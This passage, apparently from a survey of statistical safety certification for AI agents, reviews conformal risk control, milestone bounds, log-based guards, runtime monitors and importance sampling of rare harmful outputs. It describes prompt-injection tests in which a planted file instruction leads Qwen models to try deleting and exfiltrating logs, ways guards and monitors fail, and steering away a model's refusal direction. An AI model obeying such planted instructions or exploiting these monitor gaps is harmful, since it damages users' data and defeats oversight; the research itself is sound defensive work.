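Kotte tested the method on a three-stage text-processing pipeline that finds names in news articles, links them to database entries and assigns them types. The aim was for all three stages to be right, in the conformal sense, at least 90% of the time. Calibrating each stage separately at 90% achieved 86.5%, splitting the error budget across stages with the union bound achieved 93.4%, and calibrating on the highest score achieved 96.4%. In a simulated extension to six stages, separate calibration achieved only about 53%, close to 0.9⁶.

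The joint method's 96.4% coverage is further from the 90% target than the union bound's, although Kotte presents it as an advantage. Under the paper's theorem, average coverage should be between 90% and 90.1% with 1,000 calibration examples and no tied scores. The method achieved the same 96.4% when the target was 95%, and only 76.6% when it was 80%. Many examples probably shared the same score, so the threshold could move only in large jumps. The experiment confirms that separate calibration can fail, but doesn't show how much the joint method would save on an agent.

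### ToolChain-CRC

Opoku and Banahene apply conformal risk control to complete runs of agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Their method, ToolChain-CRC, gives each step a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1 while the agent works, based for example on whether a retrieved document supports the question. It combines the scores into

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T)

and accepts the run if S is at most a threshold. An auditor later labels each step of the calibration runs. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run with at least one failed step, and 0 otherwise. The developers then set the threshold with the usual conformal risk control formula.

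The theorem limits the expected loss on the next run to α if complete runs are exchangeable. Dependence between steps can't invalidate this bound, because S only has to rank the runs, even though its formula resembles the product rule. Dependence can still make the ranking poor. An episode of 200 steps that each score 0.01 gets S = 0.87, so it ranks as riskier than a short episode with one step scored at 0.8.

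S is known only after the run is over. A question-answering system can still withhold its answer at that point, but the office assistant would already have sent the payment. ToolChain-CRC therefore adds an alarm that can stop a run early. The alarm resembles a betting test whose wealth grows when losses exceed α, and the probability of a false alarm is at most δ. This guarantee limits needless stops but doesn't limit missed failures. The alarm's formula also uses losses that depend on the auditor's labels, which aren't available while the agent is running.

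Opoku and Banahene tested the method on simulations and scripted agents with deterministic tools. They did not use a commercial language model. Each test began under the calibration conditions, and then retrieval became harder or tools became less reliable. The table shows the share of post-change tasks in which the system accepted a faulty run. The target was 8%.

| Test | Final answer only | Whole episode, fixed threshold | ToolChain-CRC |
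|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Question answering from public text | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Retrieval and tool loop | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

In the first two tests, calibrating on whole episodes brought most or all of the improvement. In the third, the fixed episode-level threshold let through faulty runs at nearly three times the target rate, because the new runs were no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. ToolChain-CRC met the target, which limits faulty runs as a share of all tasks, by intervening in 86.4% of tasks. It accepted the runs in the other 13.6%, and about 40% of those were faulty.

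To adapt to drift, ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. It reports an effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which falls when a few runs carry most of the weight. A second theorem limits the expected loss to

α + L · W,

with a chosen confidence. W is the distance between the weighted calibration runs and the current runs, and L is the fastest rate at which risk can change with distance. The theorem assumes that such an L exists for the features the developers chose to describe a run. If those features miss a new kind of tool failure, W can be small while the risk is high.

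In an audit of one simulated stream, the estimated margin for drift and sampling error was typically 0.675. Adding this to the target of 0.08 gives a limit of about 75%, which provides almost no assurance of safety. Even that limit may be too low, because the audit estimated W from the distance between average features, which can be zero for two very different distributions. Opoku and Banahene describe the margin as a warning sign rather than exact control, which seems the right way to use it. The system accepted faulty runs in only 0.3% of tasks in this test, but it intervened in 97.7%.

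### Combining certificates for separate stages

Calibrating on whole episodes requires every stage's results on the same episodes. Sometimes these shared results aren't available, for example when different companies supply the stages and each provides only its own certificate. Li asks how much a later audit can then improve on the union bound.

If two stages fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both fail with probability q₁₂, the chance that at least one fails is exactly p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂. With more than two stages, adding the individual failure probabilities and subtracting the joint failure probability of every pair gives a lower bound on the risk. For example, if three stages always fail on the same episodes, with probability p, the true risk is p, but this calculation gives 3p − 3p = 0.

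A valid upper bound, which Hunter published in 1976, subtracts fewer overlaps. Draw the stages as points and connect them with K − 1 links so that every stage is connected and there are no loops. This is called a spanning tree. Then

Pr(at least one stage fails) ≤ Σ pₖ − Σ qᵢⱼ, with the second sum over the links only.

The bound holds because we can start at one stage and add the others along the links, and each new stage adds at most the probability that it fails and the stage it links to does not. For the three identical stages, the bound is 3p − 2p = p, which is exact. The auditors can choose the best tree after seeing the data, provided their confidence limits hold for all stages and all pairs at once.

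No amount of data on pairs of stages can determine the risk of an episode with three or more stages. Li constructs two cases in which each of three stages fails half the time and any two of them both fail 27% of the time. At least one stage fails in 73% of episodes in the first case and 96% in the second. The spanning-tree bound gives 96%, so it is the tightest upper bound that these data allow.

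The overlaps also have to be large enough to detect. If two stages fail together in 0.1% of episodes, an audit needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of observing at least one joint failure. Until one is observed, the certified overlap is zero and the audit provides no improvement.

The "agent" in Li's experiments is a two-stage classifier of network traffic. The first stage picks a general category, such as a denial-of-service attack, and the second picks the variant. A stage fails if its conformal set of possible labels omits the true label. Li tested six open models on two datasets, with a total error budget of 10%, but did not test more than two stages. The table gives the average upper limits on the chance that either stage fails.

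| Method | Average limit |
|---|---|
| Union bound from the error budgets | 10.0% |
| Joint audit, small sample | 12.4% |
| Joint audit, large sample | 8.6% |
| Separate certificates plus certified overlap, large sample | 9.9% |

In relative terms, the joint audit's limit was 13.7% lower than the union bound, and the separate certificates' limit was 0.6% lower. Small audits gave a worse result than the union bound, and even with large audits, only seven of the 12 model-dataset combinations had a limit below 10%.

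The joint audit is an ordinary Clopper-Pearson test of whole episodes, so its gain doesn't depend on a theory of how stages combine. Much of that gain comes from some stages failing less often than their budgets allowed, rather than from overlap. The stages' measured failure rates add up to about 8.4% on average, and overlap reduced the actual rate only to 7.3%. For someone who can run the whole chain, testing it directly seems clearly better than combining certificates.

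Li also found that the way testers define labels can create overlap artificially. In an earlier version of the experiment, the second stage's label was a renamed copy of the first stage's, and the correlation between failures averaged 0.78. With a real second task, it averaged 0.30 and was near zero on one of the two datasets. On the other, using different models for the two stages barely changed the correlation (0.509 instead of 0.513), because some inputs were hard for every model.

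Correlated failures make a second model less effective as a backup guard. If two components each fail 5% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.30, the chance that both fail is 1.7%, compared with 0.25% if they failed independently. This increases risk when safety depends on one component catching the other's mistakes. The same correlation lowers the chance that at least one fails from 9.75% to 8.3%, which helps when any single failure is harmful.

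### Milestones and what a failure erases

Some harms occur only if several steps succeed in order. A hijacked office assistant might have to create a false supplier, raise its payment limit, approve an invoice and release the money. Testers can start the agent from a prepared state before each step and check whether it completes that step, counting a failure as a safe outcome.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what a record of only failures proves about a campaign of B attempts, each a try at one milestone. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Under full reset, any failure sends it back to the start, as when a rejected invoice leads the office to delete the false supplier. If progress is kept, the supplier and the raised limit stay in place, and the agent can retry the failed step.

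If each of k milestones has the same small success probability p, the chance of completing the task is roughly

Bpᵏ under full reset, and (Bp)ᵏ/k! if progress is kept.

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case. With four milestones, it multiplies the risk by 16 in the second.

The main example uses a real record from 2024, when Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a four-milestone task. Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts this record covers if the chance of completing the task is to stay below 1%, with 97.5% confidence:

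1. If the success probabilities are p₁ to p₄, all 40 runs fail with probability [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰. The certificate has to cover every set of values for which this is at least 2.5%.
2. Among these, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four are equal. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 8.81%, so the product is about 6.02 × 10⁻⁵.
3. Under full reset, the agent has to pass all four milestones in a row. In B attempts, such a run can end in B − 3 places, so by the union bound the risk is at most (B − 3) × 6.02 × 10⁻⁵. This stays below 1% up to B = 169.
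4. If progress is kept, the agent needs any four successes among its B attempts. At p = 8.81%, the probability is about 0.8% for ten attempts and just over 1% for eleven.

The same 40 failures therefore cover 169 attempts under full reset but only 10 if progress is kept. A computer-assisted calculation of the exact risk raises the full-reset figure to 185. The table shows how the results of the simpler calculation change with the number of milestones and failures.

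| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Covering a campaign of a million attempts at four milestones, with a risk of at most 0.01%, takes about 1,200 failed runs under full reset and 16 million if progress is kept. Developers may therefore gain more by making the office software undo a suspicious sequence than by testing the assistant longer.

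Many systems fall in between, with checkpoints that save progress at some milestones. A stretch of ℓ milestones between checkpoints takes roughly 1/p^ℓ attempts, so in a long campaign the agent will almost certainly get through the short stretches, and the risk depends on the longer ones. When the permitted risk is very small, the most efficient test divides its runs equally among the milestones in the longer stretches and gives almost none to the rest.

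### Limits after every history

Using complete runs alone, testers would need about 61,000 failures, instead of the milestone method's 40, to show that the agent finishes the four-milestone task with probability at most 6.02 × 10⁻⁵. The milestone method needs fewer because it makes a strong assumption about the steps. The minimum sample sizes for repeated trials still apply to tests that assume nothing about the steps.

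The assumption is that after every possible history, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than in the test. The history includes everything the agent remembers, its earlier failures, and any help from users. Liu and colleagues impose a corresponding condition on every safe state, but theirs sets a lower limit on safety instead of an upper limit on success. The agent may adapt and the attempts need not be independent, as long as no history raises its chances above the limit.

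A limit on the average chance is not enough. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hidden event occurs with probability r. If it occurs, every attempt in the campaign succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails. Testers who start a fresh campaign for each run measure a success rate of r at each milestone. If they multiply the rates for two milestones, they get a probability of r² that the agent completes the task in two attempts, but the true probability is r. With r = 1%, the true risk is 100 times what they calculated.

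The hidden event could be the provider's choice of model version, or an office having switched off its payment checks. In the four-milestone example, if r were 8.8%, the agent would still have a 2.5% chance of failing all 40 fresh runs. It would complete the task in 8.8% of campaigns, even though the certificate put the limit at 1%.

The test can't be used to check whether the assumption holds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call it the transport assumption, because it is needed to apply results from prepared states to the states an agent reaches by itself. An agent that learns from its failures can violate it. The method also assumes that an agent can't bypass the milestones, so the certificate doesn't cover a hijacked assistant that bypasses them by changing an existing supplier's bank details. Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that milestone estimates can understate how often agents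 complete whole tasks, which is the kind of error that makes a certificate false.

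## Certificates built from logs of the environment

Most of the certificates so far describe one agent, so developers who replace its model have to test again. Baheri and Wei instead estimate how the environment responds to each type of action and calculate the worst that any agent could do behind a given guard. For the office assistant, the environment includes the mail server, the payment service and the company's files. A payment service handles a transfer the same way whichever model requests it, so a certificate based on the service's behaviour can remain valid after developers replace the model.

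Baheri and Wei's bound also deals with a problem that limits scenario optimization. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that once blocking changes an agent's later proposals, recordings of unguarded runs may not determine how the guarded agent behaves. Baheri and Wei don't have to predict how the agent will react to blocking, because their bound allows for any reaction.

### From transcripts to a finite chain

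Because an agent's transcript can take endlessly many forms, engineers first reduce it to a short list of true-or-false facts, such as "the user has confirmed this invoice" and "an unsafe payment has gone out". Each combination of true and false values is a state, so ten facts give at most 1,024 states. The engineers also sort tool calls into a fixed set of actions, such as paying a listed supplier or changing a supplier's bank details. One action, HALT, hands the task to a person and ends the episode safely. Unsafe states are permanent, since nobody can reverse the payment. A guard is a list of the actions permitted in each state, always including HALT.

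The central assumption, called the Markov property, is that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. This makes the environment a finite Markov chain controlled by the agent's actions. The agent can still use its whole transcript to choose those actions.

If the probabilities P were known, the worst-case risk would be easy to compute. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability with which any agent behind the guard could reach an unsafe state from state s within k more steps. V₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For any other state in which the episode is still running,

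V_k(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum is over next states s′ and the maximum is over permitted actions a. This calculation is called value iteration. An agent that remembers its history or acts at random can't do more harm than one that always takes the maximising action, because its memory doesn't affect what the environment does next.

### Estimating the probabilities

The developers estimate P by counting how often each next state followed each state-action pair in their logs. However, the number of records can depend on the outcomes. If the logging agent stops using a payment service after the first failed payment, that failure determines how many payments the log contains, so formulas that assume a fixed sample size don't apply.

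Baheri and Wei address this by fixing a sample budget n₀ for each pair before anyone looks at the logs. The estimate uses only the pair's first n₀ records. If a pair has fewer than n₀ records, the method treats its probabilities as completely unknown. Developers can't choose budgets after seeing the counts, so Baheri and Wei recommend a confidence sequence or held-out data for those who already have the logs.

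The engineers also list the k next states that could follow each action. If R pairs have more than one possible outcome, then with probability at least 1 − δ every true distribution lies within a distance

β = √((2/n₀) ln((2^k − 2)R/δ))

of its estimate. This is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

Robust value iteration repeats the calculation above with the most harmful distribution within that distance. It finds this distribution by moving β/2 of the probability from the least risky next states to the riskiest one. The amount is half of β because moved probability adds to the distance twice, once where it is removed and once where it is added. If the result for a task of T steps is at most ε, then with confidence 1 − δ over the logs, every agent behind the guard causes harm with probability at most ε.

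### A three-state example

Suppose the office assistant's environment has three states: Open (an invoice is waiting), Harmed (an unsafe payment has gone out) and Ended. In Open, the assistant can pay a listed supplier, change a supplier's bank details, or halt. Either of the first two actions could lead to any of the three states.

The budget is 10,000 records per action. Of the first 10,000 logged payments, 9,000 left another invoice open, 1,000 ended the task and none caused harm. The logging agent never changed bank details. With k = 3, R = 2 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.0331, so the worst case moves 1.66% of the probability from Ended to Harmed.

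Changing bank details missed its budget, so the worst case is that it always causes harm. The guard has to forbid it. With only payments and HALT permitted, the risk over one, two and three steps is:

1. V₁ = 0.0166
2. V₂ = 0.0166 + 0.9 × 0.0166 = 0.0315
3. V₃ = 0.0166 + 0.9 × 0.0315 = 0.0449

The certified risk for a three-step task is therefore 4.5%, even though none of the logged payments caused harm. A Clopper-Pearson limit on the chance that a payment causes harm, splitting δ between the two actions in the same way, would give about 0.11%. The L1 bound is much looser here because it doesn't shrink when harm is rare. Certifying 0.1% with it would take about 20 million logged payments.

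According to Baheri and Wei's comparison, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use Clopper-Pearson limits in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their guard also tracks how much of the permitted risk remains, and they prove that it allows every safe way of acting in the estimated model and no unsafe one. They draw a set number of samples for each pair from a simulator, whereas Baheri and Wei use logs of whatever an agent did. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from a fixed dataset, and guarantees with a chosen confidence that the guard permits only actions that meet a safety threshold.

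### Choosing the guard

The developers can choose the guard using the same logs used to certify it. The confidence sets describe the environment, so if they contain the true probabilities, the calculation is valid for every possible guard at once. In scenario optimization, by contrast, tuning a guard on the test episodes weakens the bound.

Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by permitting every action and removes one at a time until the bound meets the target. It favours removing actions when doing so greatly reduces risk and a competent agent would rarely need them. A guard that permits only HALT always meets the target, so the algorithm always returns a certified guard, but it may not find the least restrictive one.

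They first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid where they knew the true probabilities. One guard, built from 12,000 logged episodes with a target of 10%, had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. They then drew 100 new datasets at each of two sample sizes and built a guard from each dataset. The true risk was below the certified limit in all 200 cases. The first guard forbade about half of all state-action pairs, but would have forbidden only a quarter if it could have used the surplus records that the method discards.

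### A hazard missing from the logs

The second test used a simulated file system with tools to read, write, delete and send files and to change permissions. Harm meant changing permissions in the production directory before getting confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either. The table compares five guards built from these logs, with results averaged over 200 repetitions. The third column shows how often an agent trying to cause harm succeeded.

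| Guard based on | Certified risk | Harm by a hostile agent | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probabilities, taken as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Risk of the logging agent alone | 0% (that agent only) | 100% | 0% |
| Forbidding pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's confidence sets | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The first guard certified zero risk because its point estimates gave events missing from the logs a probability of zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also found that guards built on such estimates can violate their safety limits.

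Baheri and Wei's certified risk of zero seems to come from the engineers' lists of possible outcomes, since 4,000 episodes without a failure can't by themselves show that the unsafe rate is zero. The guard apparently blocked every action that could lead to harm according to those lists, so the estimated probabilities hardly mattered. With 4,000 records per pair, permitting even one action that could directly cause harm would usually have added at least two percentage points to the certified risk. Blocking all such actions is probably the most useful way to apply the method to rare harms, but the certificate then depends on the lists being complete.

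### What 1,050 clean episodes add

Baheri and Wei then tested this guard on seven agents without refitting it. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were Qwen2.5 models from 2024, in three small sizes and at two temperatures. Each agent ran 150 episodes. In 39 of them, the first file the agent read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the guard blocked a call, the model could try again, but four blocked calls in a row ended the episode.

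None of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. The table shows four of the agents, with the models at temperature 0.

| Agent | Unsafe without guard | Success without guard | Success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

Without the guard, the largest model did harm in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. With the guard, it still tried to delete the logs in all 39, but the guard blocked every attempt. The mid-sized model succeeded more often with the guard because the guard blocked its premature permission change, and the model then got the confirmation it had skipped.

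With 95% confidence, the clean episodes alone put each agent's unsafe rate below 2% and the average across the seven agents below 0.29%. These limits apply only to the seven models and the tested mix of ordinary tasks and one scripted attack. The log-based certificate also covers untested models, but only if its assumptions hold. The clean episodes are consistent with those assumptions, but there are far too few of them to confirm a risk of zero.

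### When the assumptions fail

The chosen facts have to capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. For example, if paying a supplier is riskier when someone changed the supplier's bank details yesterday, the facts have to include whether those details changed recently.

Baheri and Wei calculate how much the bound rises when outcomes depend slightly on history as well as on the current state and action. If the distributions of outcomes after different histories are at most η apart in L1 distance for the same state and action, the bound rises by at most Tη/2 over T steps, because up to a further η/2 of the probability can shift to worse outcomes at each step. For a 200-step office episode, η must be at most five in a million to keep this increase within 0.05 percentage points.

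They also test whether the previous state helps predict the next one. In the file system, the test found no such dependence for any of the 15 pairs with enough data. After they deleted the fact recording confirmation, it found dependence in four of seven pairs. The test can therefore detect a missing fact, but it can't show that η is small enough. The largest measured difference in the intact file system was 0.08, which would add a penalty of about 40 percentage points over ten steps. Differences of up to 0.20 could easily arise by chance, so the true η may be zero, but the data don't rule out a value large enough to make a probabilistic bound useless. The penalty disappears if the guard blocks every action that could lead to harm, because probability then can't shift to a risky outcome.

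Leaving a real outcome out of the list of possible outcomes can make the certificate false, whereas including outcomes that never occur only loosens the bound. For example, engineers might forget that a payment service can time out and then pay twice. If the logs contain no example of this, the calculation will not reveal the mistake.

The environment's responses also must not depend on which model is acting. This is plausible for a file system if the action types record every detail that matters, such as the file's location, but less plausible when the environment includes people. In the simulated file system, each read obtained confirmation half the time, regardless of the model. A more persuasive model might get approval from a real employee more often, and estimates based on the old logs would then understate its chance of reaching the states where payments are permitted.

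### Modelling the agent instead

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also reduces transcripts to true-or-false facts and fits a Markov chain, but this chain describes the agent and its environment together. In a household example, when the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, so the chain gives that transition a probability of 16.85%. During a run, the monitor looks up the current state and calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

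With enough data, the chain's estimate of the probability of staying safe is within ε of the true value, with confidence 1 − δ. This guarantee concerns the accuracy of the prediction and doesn't limit how often the monitored agent causes harm. The chain describes how the agent behaves without interventions, and changing the model requires building a new chain.

The experiments use too few runs to meet the conditions for the guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 recorded runs for each task, but they calculate that accuracy to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. The results are still useful as measurements. The agent in the table is built on GPT-4o-mini, an older model.

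| Monitor | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented most harm but also kept it from completing most tasks. Warnings preserved about 80% of the original completion rate and cut unsafe behaviour by about two-thirds.

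Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on simulated self-driving software that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 70%, it warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 30%, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

Two related methods also model the agent's own behaviour. *SafetyDrift* (2026) replaces the general-purpose model checker with closed-form formulas, and finds that the point at which harm becomes hard to avoid depends on the type of task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also checks whether the fitted chain reproduces the time runs take to finish. The chain passed for all seven agent frameworks tested, but this doesn't prove that the Markov property holds.

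### Uncertain facts and logical rules

All these methods need software that can tell which facts are true. Ray points out that a rule such as "never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" depends on a judge that can make mistakes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives each uncertain fact a range of probabilities and uses logical rules to calculate how the uncertainty spreads through a run. For a tool that removes sensitive data, the upper end of the range is a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the tool's failure rate.

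Suppose an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and emails it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 90%, file B with probability 20%, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time. The email leaks data if file B is sensitive, or if file A is sensitive and the tool fails.

If these events were independent, the risk would be 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues do not assume this. In the worst case, the tool fails only when file A is sensitive and file B is not, so the risk is 10% + 20% = 30%. A monitor that blocks emails with a risk of at least 30% would therefore block this one, but would let it through if it assumed independence. The difference can be much larger. If an agent runs the same tool twice on one file, assuming independence gives a 1% chance that both runs fail, but a tool that misses an account number once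 will probably miss it again.

Finding the exact worst case takes time that grows exponentially with the number of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that considers facts only in pairs, and prove that it never gives a lower risk than the exact calculation. The theorem assumes the input limits are correct, so developers who want 95% confidence in the result have to divide δ among the tools they tested.

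The method was tested on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, with blocking thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%. It blocked every action that the exact calculation would have blocked, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct by the same standard. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of those actions on the first benchmark. The average calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, compared with one to seven seconds for an earlier method. However, the input probabilities were randomly generated, and the tests excluded complex runs for which the exact answer could not be computed. The results show that the approximation is close to the exact worst case, but they don't measure how often a real agent would leak data.

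The bound gets looser as runs get longer. If an agent merges 40 files, each with a 2.5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%. The method also needs a rule for what each tool does to sensitive data, which is hard to provide when agents write their own scripts. Finally, it assumes that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail. An attacker who knows which formats the removal tool misses could break this assumption by choosing a document's format.

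### A proposal for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single guard can certify an agent, because the relevant information arrives at different times. They propose three layers. The first checks the agent's plan against the user's instructions and policy before the agent acts. The second checks whether the system was certified for the current conditions, and the third monitors execution. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption, which is called assume-guarantee reasoning. As described, the third layer mostly controls speed, force and collisions, so the argument fits robots better than office software.

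In an illustration with a care robot, the three layers work with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%, so by the union bound all three work at least 77% of the time. If the second and third probabilities rise to 94% and 96% for plans that have passed the earlier layers, the chain rule gives a probability of 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 85.7% that all three work.

Bensalem and colleagues make a mistake in the illustration's other figures. They assume that each pair of layers fails together 2% of the time, start from 77%, add all three overlaps, and call the resulting 83% a lower bound on safety. Adding every overlap can overstate safety, and their own exact calculation gives 82.6%. The spanning-tree bound gives a valid 81%. The inputs are also inconsistent, because exact formulas for the same probability give both 82.6% and 85.7%. They describe the figures as illustrative and the bounds as a target for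 certification, because nobody yet knows how to estimate the layers' probabilities reliably from an agent's runs.

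## Estimating events too rare to sample directly

Without assumptions about the agent, certifying an unsafe rate of at most one in a million takes about three million episodes with no unsafe events. Estimating such a rate takes more, because the relative standard error of a direct estimate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of episodes and p is the true rate. Reducing that error to 10% for a rate of 10⁻⁶ takes about 100 million episodes.

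Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 need far fewer runs than direct sampling. Some use additional information, such as the probability the model gives to each token. Others assume a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution. Most of these methods start from a single prompt and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to harm.

A single answer per prompt reveals little about rare harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it sampled 10,000 answers per request. The corresponding figures for Phi-4 were 1.0% and 27.1%.

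### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling replaces the model with an altered version that misbehaves often, then corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability of a complete run x under the real model and q(x) its probability under the altered one, which statisticians call the proposal. The judge's verdict h(x) is 1 if the run is unsafe and 0 otherwise. After N runs of the altered model, the estimated unsafe rate is

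(1/N) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the run's weight. Developers who have both models can calculate it by multiplying the ratios for each token in the run. On average, the estimate equals the true rate, provided the altered model can produce every unsafe run that the real one can.

Suppose the office assistant obeys a certain fraudulent email in two of every 100,000 episodes. An altered version obeys it in 20% of episodes. Each unsafe run is 10,000 times as likely under the altered version, so it gets a weight of 0.0001. In 1,000 runs of the altered version, about 200 are unsafe, and the estimate is 200 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative standard error of about 6%. Direct sampling would need 12.5 million episodes to be as precise.

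Angell and colleagues alter their models by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They average this activity over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and treat the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents refusal. Partly removing this direction makes the model more willing to comply. To limit how much the importance weights vary, they can also blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

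With 1,000 altered runs per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct runs. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate rates of about 10⁻⁴. The evidence is weaker for such low rates, because at a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 direct runs produce only about one harmful answer, which is compatible with any rate from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also left out requests for which the direct runs found no harm.

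Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. Averaged over five repetitions, its estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harm. But in the first two categories their altered model gave harmful answers less often than the original did, which suggests that they had tuned it poorly. The true rates, 0.25% to 3.8%, were also high enough that the same number of direct samples would typically have been off by only 7% to 28%. The retest is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs on rare events.

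Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording of one request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards, and the estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, rewording raised Phi-4's rate from about one in a million to 19%. An office that wants a rate for its whole inbox therefore still has to sample many emails.

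### When the altered model misses a failure

Suppose the same fraudulent email also leads the office assistant to change a supplier's bank details in eight of every 100,000 episodes. The true unsafe rate is then 10⁻⁴. The altered assistant is more likely to pay the fraudster directly but less likely to change bank details, which it does only once in a million episodes.

In 1,000 runs of the altered assistant, the developers will almost certainly see only direct payments. They will estimate a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true value, with a standard error of 6%. If many teams repeated this experiment, about one in 1,000 would see a changed bank record. That run has a weight of 80, so it would raise the team's estimate to 8%. The average estimate over all teams would equal the true rate, but nearly every team would get an estimate that is too low, with a small standard error that makes it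 look precise.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If the true rate is μ and the altered model is unsafe with probability r, the variance of the estimate is

(μ²/N) [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term is large when the altered model rarely fails. The χ² in the second term measures how much the altered model's mix of failures differs from the real model's. In the bank-details example, the first term is 4 and the second is about 640,000. The true standard error is therefore about 25 times the rate, which is larger than the standard error from 1,000 direct runs.

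The developers can't reliably detect a large χ² from their data, because the altered model hardly ever produces the runs that would reveal it. A common check, the effective sample size, uses only the weights of the sampled runs. Yang and colleagues warn that these weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

Liu, Didier and colleagues measured an error of this kind with a very small model that writes children's stories. They tuned an altered version to produce highly toxic stories and used its samples to estimate how often the original model produces them, to within 3%. When they reused the same samples with a looser definition of toxicity, the estimate was 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, but the true rate was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, because the altered model had produced mainly the most toxic stories and too few of the milder ones.

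One safeguard is to choose at random before each episode whether to run the real assistant or the altered one. If both are equally likely, no weight can exceed 2, so a single run can't distort the estimate. But the developers in the example would still have a 96% chance of missing the changed bank details in 1,000 episodes. Angell and colleagues' blending limits the ratio for each token instead, so the weight of a long run can still become very large.

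Importance sampling from an altered model does not reduce the number of runs needed for a distribution-free certificate. The altered model's probabilities must also add up to 1, so it can make some runs more likely only by making others less likely. If the unsafe runs are among those it makes less likely, finding them takes more runs than direct sampling would. Importance sampling needs fewer runs only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the real one, and a sample from the altered model is poor evidence of that.

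### Other ways to reach rare runs

Steering a model toward harm usually requires examples of harm, which are hard to get when the failure is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead train an altered model to increase a related quantity that is easy to calculate, such as the probability of a command the failure would require. They penalize the altered model for straying too far from the original.

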